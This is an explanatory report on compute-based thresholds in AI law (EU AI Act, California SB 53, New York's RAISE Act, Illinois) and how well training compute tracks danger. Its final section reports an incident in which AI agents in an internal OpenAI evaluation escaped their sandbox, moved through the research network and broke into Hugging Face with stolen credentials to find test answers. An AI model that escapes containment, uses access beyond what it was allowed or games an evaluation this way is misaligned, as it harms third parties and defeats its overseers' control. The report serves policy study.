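# Imperfect Early AI Thresholds or Waiting for Validated Measures

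## What AI thresholds are and why some came before good measures

An AI threshold is a fixed line on some measurement of an AI model or its developer. When the model or developer crosses that line, the developer takes on a duty, such as telling a government agency about the model or publishing a safety plan. Between 2023 and 2026, the United States federal government, the European Union and the states of California, New York and Illinois all adopted thresholds for the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer. All five mainly measured the amount of arithmetic used to train the model.

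The amount of computation is an easily measured proxy for dangers that are hard to measure. Lawmakers wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or escape its developer's control. They set the thresholds in the first of these rules even though no test could reliably determine that at the time.

### Training compute

A modern AI model is, at bottom, a very long list of numbers. To train one, developers feed it a piece of text, compare its guess at the next word with the real next word, and adjust the numbers slightly so that the next guess will be better. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications, and one such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total over the whole of training is the model's training compute. (FLOP here is a count. The similar-looking "FLOPS"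 usually means operations per second, the speed of a chip.)

The totals are too long to write out, so laws give them in scientific notation. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 has one more zero. The European threshold (10^25) and the American one (10^26) look almost the same on the page, but the American one is ten times higher. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is at three times the European threshold and less than a third of the American one. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second, together they perform 10^19 a second. They pass 10^25 on the twelfth day and reach 10^26 after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

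More training compute tends to make a model more capable because it allows for a bigger model, more training text, or both. A common rule of thumb for the standard design is that training compute is roughly six times the number of adjustable numbers in the model times the number of word-pieces in its training text. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers and about 17 trillion word-pieces of text therefore needs about 10^26 operations. A bigger model has room for more patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to find. It is also hard for a model to guess the next line of a chemistry paper or a computer program well without picking up some chemistry or programming. Researchers found that the guesses improved smoothly enough with compute that they could forecast a large model's accuracy from small trial runs, though not which particular skills it would have.

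This tendency has exceptions. Better data and methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, and the count excludes the computation a model uses to work through problems after training. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that training compute was a sensible thing to regulate when "a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations", but that capability now comes increasingly from how people run a trained model. How well compute tracks danger is a separate question.

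Compute was a more practical basis for a threshold than any test of danger. A developer has to plan chips and training time in advance, so it knows roughly where a model will fall before training starts, whereas a test of what a model can do requires a model to test. California's statute makes this preference explicit. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether a developer can know before training that the law will cover it, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria all concern convenience, and they explain fairly well why a threshold based on compute could come before one based on danger.

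### The laws that use a compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models "with systemic risk". The Commission can also put a model in that class itself, and it can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text, although Bertuzzi (2026) reported that April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update.

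Developers in the European class must notify the Commission and must assess and mitigate their models' systemic risks. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can now demand information, request access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and notes that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act, does not change these powers.

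California supplied the American template with SB 53, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anyone who trains such a model, or sets out to, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

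The heavier duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a written framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A company that used 10^26 operations but earned only $400 million would have to do little more than provide a fact sheet, report incidents and be honest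 about risk.

Accounts of New York's RAISE Act written in 2025 are out of date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and she signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments replaced a compute-based test for the largest developers with California's revenue threshold. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large developers to file an ownership statement and pay the running costs of the office that oversees them.

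Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its main addition as a yearly audit by an independent third party. The bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The law takes effect in stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, the date Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gave when it passed.

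| Law | Compute line | Dates and status in December 2026 | Main duty above the line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023; President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Report to the federal government | Ansari |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force; duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Notify the Commission; assess and mitigate systemic risks | European Commission |
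| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million revenue, also a safety framework and risk summaries | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, with incident reports in 72 hours and an ownership statement from large developers | New York State Senate |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in New York, plus yearly outside audits of large developers | Illinois General Assembly |

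No federal successor to the revoked order is in force. Two members of Congress proposed one in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). President Trump has also ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", but in June 2026 AP found no indication that the White House had gone to court against one (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

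The state laws cover any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is based. But they cover few developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counted only a handful of models above 10^26 in mid-2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Capability thresholds in developers' own policies

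Developers have also set capability thresholds for themselves. These mark things a model can do, such as giving real help to a person with ordinary scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first safety policy built around such thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Developers generally test their new models, and a model that reaches a threshold needs tighter security or stronger safeguards. These policies were voluntary at first, but the state laws have made them partly compulsory. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, once those duties start, a large developer that breaks its own framework will face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat. A compute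 threshold set by a legislature therefore now triggers a duty for companies to set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is more directly related to the danger than a count of operations is, but that alone does not make it reliable. The company picks both the threshold and the test, and the Illinois auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether the threshold is in the right place.

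### The question

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers who have to decide before the science is ready. Acting early may entrench ineffective policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The dispute is over whether to adopt a crude trigger now, with the duties attached to it, or to have no binding trigger until a measure has been validated. A measure is validated when evidence shows that it tracks what officials use it to judge, under the conditions in which they will use it.

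The duties belong in the question because they determine how serious a mistake is. Any threshold will miss some dangerous models (false negatives) and catch some harmless ones (false positives). A false positive that makes a company produce a fact sheet is a nuisance, but the same error under a law that banned the model would be a serious loss. Under the five instruments, crossing the threshold does not by itself lead to a ban, or even require a developer to get official approval before release. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends the three state laws for roughly this reason, calling mandatory transparency the right start for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

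During a wait for validated measures, developers would still be subject to ordinary law on fraud and negligence, and they could keep their voluntary policies. They would be free only of the duties that come from crossing a threshold.

Many defenders of the thresholds accept that compute is a poor gauge of danger, so showing this does not settle much either. A poor gauge today could still be better than a good one in 2030, though it could be worse if the good one is close to ready and the poor one proves hard to remove. Ziosi presents SB 53 as a way of producing the evidence that later policy will need. If that is right, a legislature that waits for a validated measure may be delaying the work needed to validate one.

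## The difference between an initial filter and a risk measure

Defenders of compute thresholds who accept that compute is a poor gauge of danger reply that the threshold is only an initial filter, a more limited role than critics assume. It identifies models that deserve a closer look, and other evidence then determines what the developer must do about them. A risk measure has to meet a higher standard because it must estimate how likely and how severe the harm from a model is, accurately enough to decide which safeguards the model needs.

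An airport metal detector is a filter. It beeps at belt buckles, but this does little harm because an officer then searches the passenger and finds the buckle. The alarm alone would not justify sending the passenger to prison. The detector also misses plastic explosives, so a passenger carrying them may board without being searched. Similarly, a compute threshold can flag a harmless AI model, which closer evaluation can then clear, and can miss a dangerous one, which then does not get that evaluation.

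### Why compute suits the job of a filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for the filter in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They start with the claim critics dispute most, that compute tracks risk at all. They argue that more compute makes a model better at predicting text, that better prediction tends to bring more capability, and that a more capable model can do more damage in the wrong hands and has more people relying on it. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute only "a very crude proxy for risk". The overall relationship between compute and risk is looser than any of the three. In the simplest statistical model, where each quantity depends linearly on the one before it and on nothing earlier, the correlations multiply. Three hypothetical correlations of 0.8 would therefore give a correlation of about 0.51 between compute and risk.

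Their other five reasons mostly concern administration rather than danger. A developer can calculate its training compute cheaply from the model's specifications or from records of chip use, if the law specifies what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to that run's compute and, except for one small robotics model, at most about 14 percent. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The EU and California count later training stages as well, which closes a gap but makes record-keeping harder.

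Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, so a duty to guard the model against theft can take effect during training. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or training data, because it knows how many chips its customer used and for how long. Compute is also hard to game, since a developer that trains less to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model if its methods stay the same. A particular test is easier to game, because a developer could train a model to do badly on it while keeping the skill it is meant to measure.

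The last advantage is that the threshold covers few developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and those for 10^26 about $70 million, so a startup or university laboratory would rarely cross either line. This advantage shrinks over time, since they cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

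Narrow reach is an unusual advantage for an initial filter, however. Screening normally errs on the side of flagging too much, because a closer look can clear a harmless case, but nobody looks again at a case that was not flagged. A higher threshold spares small companies but risks missing dangerous models. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this trade-off and describe the options as of mid-2024. The American threshold of 10^26 operations was above the frontier, and no developer had officially reported a model that reached it. The European threshold of 10^25 fell within the range of frontier models at the time and caught a few, probably including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A threshold of 10^24 would have left the widest margin of safety, but it would have burdened developers whose models might well turn out to be harmless.

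Around the time he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the alternative of evaluating a system's actual risks, whatever its size. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece published in Transformer that autumn, seems right to answer that without a filter, somebody would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. Heim and Koessler add that testers struggle to prove a capability absent, and that results can change when a tester rewords the question. The number of users, another possible measure, is known only after release. Regulators therefore need some crude number to decide which models to examine, and the practical question is which number to use.

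Because compute is a crude metric, Heim and Koessler's main warning is that a compute threshold should not be the only basis for deciding which safeguards a model ends up needing. They argue that the cruder a metric is, the cheaper and less final the duties attached to it should be. Notifying an agency, testing the model and writing a risk assessment all meet this standard. So do precautions such as guarding the model's files against theft, as long as the developer can drop them once tests show the model does not need them. A permanent ban on release would not meet it. They also want most AI laws to apply regardless of compute, since a small model can discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright just as a large one can.

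Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds to decide when a fuller risk assessment is needed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they average 45 million monthly users in the Union, although the number of users doesn't measure how harmful a platform is. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it carries out a thorough ecological risk assessment.

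### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) combines the filter with capability thresholds, which developers use in their own safety policies, and risk thresholds, which directly set the maximum acceptable risk. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The table shows the role that Koessler and colleagues propose for the filter and each type of threshold.

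| Threshold | What it measures | Strength | Weakness | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Cheap to measure and known early | Only loosely related to harm | Initial filter for scrutiny, oversight and precautions such as security |
| Capability | What a model can do | Closer to harm, and easier to evaluate than risk | Leaves out who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself | Main trigger for further safeguards, including a pause |
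| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Concerns harm itself | Estimates are still unreliable | Helps to set capability thresholds; could decide more as estimates improve |

Capability and risk thresholds are what risk managers call risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. If a model stays below a capability threshold, or crosses it with adequate safeguards in place, the developer may release it. Koessler and colleagues do not treat compute thresholds as risk acceptance criteria. Crossing 10^26 operations should not stop a release, nor should staying below that number count as permission, since the model has not yet been assessed.

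For now, a company or regulator would use risk thresholds mostly to set capability thresholds. It would first decide how much risk to accept, for instance some maximum increase in the yearly chance of a biological attack. It would then map the steps by which a model could contribute to such an attack and estimate how much help the model could give before the increase exceeded that limit. That amount of help would become the capability threshold. The estimate is the weak step because there have been few incidents to learn from, and because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might want to misuse them.

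A capability threshold is a better proxy for risk, but not a full measure of it. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen poses much less risk if only a dozen vetted laboratories have access to it than if anyone can download it.

Many sources agree on this scheme, but they are not very independent of one another. Leonie Koessler co-wrote both papers. Koessler and colleagues also cite work by Pistillo and colleagues, then forthcoming, for the role of compute as a filter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, also concluded in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that compute is "at best" an initial filter, and cited Heim and Koessler for this view. Developers also have a stake in the question because they write their own capability thresholds. The scheme is a well-argued design, but only the legal texts can show whether lawmakers followed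 it.

### What the legal texts show about intent

Executive Order 14110 contains the clearest evidence that its drafters saw the 10^26 threshold as provisional. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to define "the set of technical conditions" that would make a model subject to reporting, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. The threshold applied only "until such technical conditions are defined".

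The order set interim rules in two more places. For cloud companies with foreign customers, it used a threshold of 10^26 operations and a minimum computing cluster size until the Secretary of Commerce determined which models could help with cyberattacks. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on safety testing, developers had to report the results of any relevant tests they had already run. The order also started work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities and gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to draw up and begin a plan for tools that would test models for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, among others.

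The order set a stopgap compute number alongside a program to build better tests, which fits the view that the threshold was an initial filter. It does not quite prove it, because the "technical conditions" could have been another compute number, and the order did not oblige the Secretary to switch to a measure of capability. The reporting duties are better evidence. Companies had to report their training plans, security measures and test results, but this section of the order set no standard that a model had to meet. Heim and Koessler point out that such reports still put pressure on a company, since none wants to tell the government that it has no security and has run no tests.

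The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its drafters evidently expected some dangerous models to be small. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this threshold made sense. Specialized biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many developers could cross a threshold low enough to cover them. Data quality also matters more to what these tools can do.

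The European drafters explained their reasoning more openly. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the paragraphs that set out the reasons for the EU law, calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and compute "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do. It adds that benchmarks should supplement the number, and that the Commission should be able to designate individual models "to complement this system". Accordingly, under the law's articles, crossing 10^25 creates only a presumption of high-impact capabilities.

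Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act*, a law-firm note, explains that the provider can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them and still poses no systemic risk. The note adds that the Commission has broad discretion to refuse, and that the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. Heim and Koessler read this procedure as the exit that a filter ought to have for models that tests have shown to be harmless. That reading seems generous, because the word "exceptionally" and the burden of proof on the provider make the exit narrow.

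The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A provider whose model is designated must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

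The filter's defenders tend to overlook a limit on this power. A designated model must have capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the high-impact class, and the recital defines that class by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. A small model that was mediocre at nearly everything but excellent at designing pathogens would not clearly fit that definition. But the annex mentions biological sequences among a model's possible inputs and outputs, so the Commission would have some basis for designating it.

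The EU AI Act requires providers of models above its compute threshold to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not just report them. Although the duty to mitigate resembles the misuse that Heim and Koessler warn against, in which compute alone determines the safeguards, they argue that the codes of practice under the Act can and should make the required mitigation depend on what the assessment finds. On that reading, compute only starts the process.

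Under California's SB 53, a general-purpose model is covered only if its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. The law has no stopgap clause or rebuttable presumption. Officials cannot add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and developers cannot exempt a model above it by proving that it is harmless. The state's yearly review covers the definitions, not individual models. The $500 million revenue test only distinguishes among developers that are already covered. The New York and Illinois laws use the same compute threshold.

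Above the compute threshold, though, SB 53 lets the capability thresholds in each large developer's own framework determine the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, except that under SB 53 the company picks the capability thresholds. So the claim about intent holds up for what happens after a model crosses the compute threshold: the federal order, the EU Act and SB 53 all treat compute as a reason for scrutiny rather than a measure of risk. The claim holds up less well for who comes under scrutiny in the first place. The EU Act has a second route to coverage besides compute. The federal order had a partial one, through the biological threshold and the Secretary's power to redefine the conditions. In California, coverage depends on compute alone, so a general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law however dangerous it is.

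### What follow-up testing cannot repair

How models are selected for further scrutiny matters a great deal. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, 10 of which are dangerous. A compute filter flags 25, including 8 of the dangerous ones.

| Invented example | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| Below the line | 2 | 73 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

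This filter would be a terrible measure of danger, because about two thirds of the models it flags are harmless, but it is rather good for choosing which models to test. A flagged model has a 32 percent chance of being dangerous (8 of 25), compared with less than 3 percent for an unflagged one (2 of 75), and evaluators have to test 25 models instead of 100.

Suppose the evaluators then test the 25 models, recognize all 8 dangerous ones, and clear 15 of the 17 harmless ones. Only 2 harmless models out of 90 would still be subject to unnecessary safeguards. That is a fair answer to the objection that the threshold would burden the developers of 17 harmless models, provided the tests themselves are not too burdensome.

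Even perfect tests would miss the 2 dangerous models below the line, because nobody tests those models. The share of dangerous models that a two-stage system catches is the share that the filter flags multiplied by the share of flagged dangerous models that the tests recognize. Here the filter flags 8 of the 10 dangerous models and the tests recognize all 8, so the system catches 0.8 × 1, or 80 percent, which is the most that any tests could achieve with this filter. If the tests recognized only 7 of the 8, the system would catch 0.8 × 0.875, or 70 percent.

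To catch more of the dangerous models, a regulator has to change which models are tested. It could lower the threshold. Suppose the lower threshold flags 60 models, including all 10 dangerous ones. Tests of the same quality would then leave about 6 of the 50 harmless models under needless safeguards, and someone would have to pay for 60 evaluations. The regulator could instead keep the threshold and let an agency call in models below it on suspicion. If the agency called in 5 such models and one was dangerous, the system would catch 9 of the 10 for the price of 30 evaluations. That is much better value, but only if the agency suspects the right models.

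Transformer's piece acknowledges that testing everything "might catch some dangerous models" that a compute filter would miss, but objects that this would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk. That objection is reasonable if a missed model does moderate damage, but much weaker if a single one could contribute to the kind of catastrophe these laws exist to prevent, because the number of wasted tests is then the wrong thing to compare. Heim and Koessler only suggest that other regulation covers part of the risk from low-compute models.

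A better reply depends on timing. Transformer expects a dangerous capability to appear first in the models with the most compute. If that is right, the filter gives early warning, because evaluators find the capability in a very large model and governments know what to look for by the time smaller models acquire it. The 2 missed models in the example would then pose a known problem. But a law would still have to cover those smaller models, and a statute whose only test is 10^26 operations does not.

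A second route also needs information, and a compute threshold provides little about the models below it. In the EU, that information would have to come from the scientific panel, published benchmarks or the Commission's own work. A more recent federal order, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, starts from capability instead. It calls for a classified benchmarking process in which a system's cyber capabilities determine whether it is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A small model could in principle qualify. But officials still have to choose which models to benchmark, and the review the order offers, a 30-day window before a developer shares a new system with other trusted partners, is voluntary.

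## How well training compute tracks danger

A law that uses compute alone to decide which models to scrutinize, as California's does, works only as well as compute distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. Critics doubted from the start that compute did this well, and by December 2026 there was enough of a record to check whether they were right.

### The early objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, wrote the fullest early critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She distinguished two claims that are often made together: that a model with more training compute is more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous.

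Hooker disputed the claim about capability by listing small models that beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B, an open model from September 2023, has 180 billion adjustable numbers, and its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion word-pieces. That took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb. Seven months later Meta released Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 15 trillion word-pieces, using roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. The newer model did better on common tests with about a fifth of the compute because it had better data and methods, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

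The harm a capable model can do depends on who has access to it, what safeguards surround it and what people could already do without it. Hooker also complained that lawmakers rarely said which danger they meant their compute thresholds to track. A threshold that suits cyberattacks may be useless for pathogen design, where the relevant models are small.

Heim and Koessler concede that both links are loose, so they disagree with Hooker mostly about how much sorting error is acceptable in a filter.

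Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, argued that governments chose the number anyway because states favor what is easy to count. If Ball is right, the spread of the 10^26 line through three state legislatures is not evidence that it works. Ease of counting is useful in a filter, so his point doesn't show that compute is a bad one, but it is a good reason to look at how the line has performed rather than how many laws contain it.

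### Computation after training

From late 2024, developers greatly improved models by having them write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This uses more inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on catastrophic risk, raised this as an objection to rules that count only training compute. He argues that the effect on those rules depends on whether the inference happens in deployment or during training.

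Training compute thresholds don't count the computation a model uses after deployment, when a user can pay for it to reason for longer or run many copies of it at once. A standard model uses about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a trillion-parameter model that writes a million tokens about one hard problem uses about 2 × 10^18 operations, one fifty-millionth of a 10^26-operation training run. With this extra computation, the model may solve problems that it would fail if it had to answer immediately. Its capability therefore depends partly on how much the user spends, and evaluators who test it on a small budget may underestimate what a user with a larger budget will later get out of it.

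Developers also use inference to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model toward the attempts that scored well. Writing those attempts is inference, but it improves the model permanently, so every later user benefits without anyone repeating it. A company can do all of this internally before releasing anything.

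A law can count inference of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes the computing for reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" in a model's total, which should cover the attempts. The bill doesn't mention the computing that a different model uses to write training material. A developer could have a very large model produce worked solutions and train a small model on them, and only the small model's own training would clearly count toward its total. Recital 111 of the EU Act is broader and includes generating synthetic data.

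The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would address this problem by tracking more uses of compute. Its 2025 draft international agreement would cap a model's total training at 10^24 operations and its post-training, the stage that includes most reinforcement learning, at 10^23. Inspectors would also monitor large clusters of chips, whatever they were running. This deals well with inference during training and partly with inference in deployment, since heavy use also needs many chips. But the cap is a hundred times lower than California's threshold, and it is a ban, a use of compute that the filter's defenders warn against.

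### What better algorithms do to a fixed line

The Falcon and Llama example is one case of a general trend. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models and tests on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. Using this scale, they estimate that the compute needed to match an older model falls by a factor of about six each year.

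At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability after *t* years is the original amount divided by 6^*t*. President Biden's executive order set the American threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. The table shows how much compute would be needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations at that date, with a slower rate of threefold a year for comparison.

| Date | At sixfold a year | At threefold a year |
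|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| October 2024 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| October 2025 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| October 2026 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate, the requirement fell below even the European line of 10^25 operations after about 15 months. The figure for October 2026, 4.6 × 10^23 operations, is enough to train a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers on fewer than 8 trillion word-pieces of text. If 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at 2024 rental prices, as Heim and Koessler estimated, that training would cost roughly $320,000.

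These numbers depend on several assumptions, some of them shaky. The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant for three years and treats capability as one quantity, but skill at designing pathogens may not have improved as fast as skill at the coding and mathematics problems that fill most benchmarks. It also assumes that every developer has the best methods, although leading companies keep many of theirs secret. Some methods help only in large runs, so the gains may be smaller for small models. And when a small model is trained on text that a large model wrote, it looks efficient partly because the large model's computation isn't counted. The slower column makes a reasonable allowance for these problems, and it still shows the requirement falling by a factor of 27.

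How much the decay matters depends on which danger the threshold is for. If lawmakers fear a specific ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, that ability stays just as dangerous when it takes less compute to train, and a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models that have it. If they mainly fear surprises from the most advanced models, a new model that matches an old one with less compute matters less, and the threshold only has to keep up with the frontier.

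The number of models above any fixed compute threshold is growing because developers spend more on training every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower thresholds. A single threshold can't be adjusted to limit regulators' workload and account for better algorithms at the same time.

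The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. California's law would not cover the latest models from China's DeepSeek, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (talk out of their safeguards) than comparable American ones. Weak safeguards are not the same as dangerous abilities, so this was at best an early, suggestive sign that training compute tracks danger poorly.

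### Anthropic's disclosure

Better evidence came on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan should know. The article was mainly about whether companies could pace themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it gave the compute figure almost as an aside.

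LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and that Anthropic had clarified on social media that the figure included reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so the comparison with California's threshold is fair.

Anthropic did not say which models it meant, so its strongest families, Mythos and Fable, could be above or below the 10^26 threshold, as could Opus 5.5. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the wording was consistent with Mythos and Fable being above it, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below it. If Nesov is right, the threshold still covers the very best models but misses those one step behind, some of which were at the frontier earlier in the year.

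Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training one model above the compute threshold, but most of its duties concern its "frontier models", each of which must exceed the threshold itself. The company's safety framework, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents must cover those models. For models below the threshold, the California Legislature only encourages developers to report incidents. Oddly, this means Anthropic could release a Claude model below the threshold that advanced the state of the art, and SB 53 would require nothing for it, even if another Claude model made the company a frontier developer. Anthropic publishes safety documents for its models anyway, but in that case it would be doing so voluntarily.

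Kaplan also said that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. This weakens one of the main practical arguments for using compute as a threshold, which is that people outside the company can check it. A cloud provider that can see the chips running may be able to, but analysts working from public information evidently got it wrong, so anyone who relied on their estimates to judge which models the law covered was probably wrong too.

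The disclosure is one company's statement about its own models, and it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. In the same article, Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A threshold on the final training run doesn't count the enormous amounts of compute that companies use for experiments, serving customers and running agents that do research.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of SB 53

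In July 2026, about six months after California's SB 53 took effect, the kind of event its supporters had warned about happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation of how well its models could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

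The sandbox had one link to the outside, an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials. The campaign took more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face, on its own, detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own evaluation.

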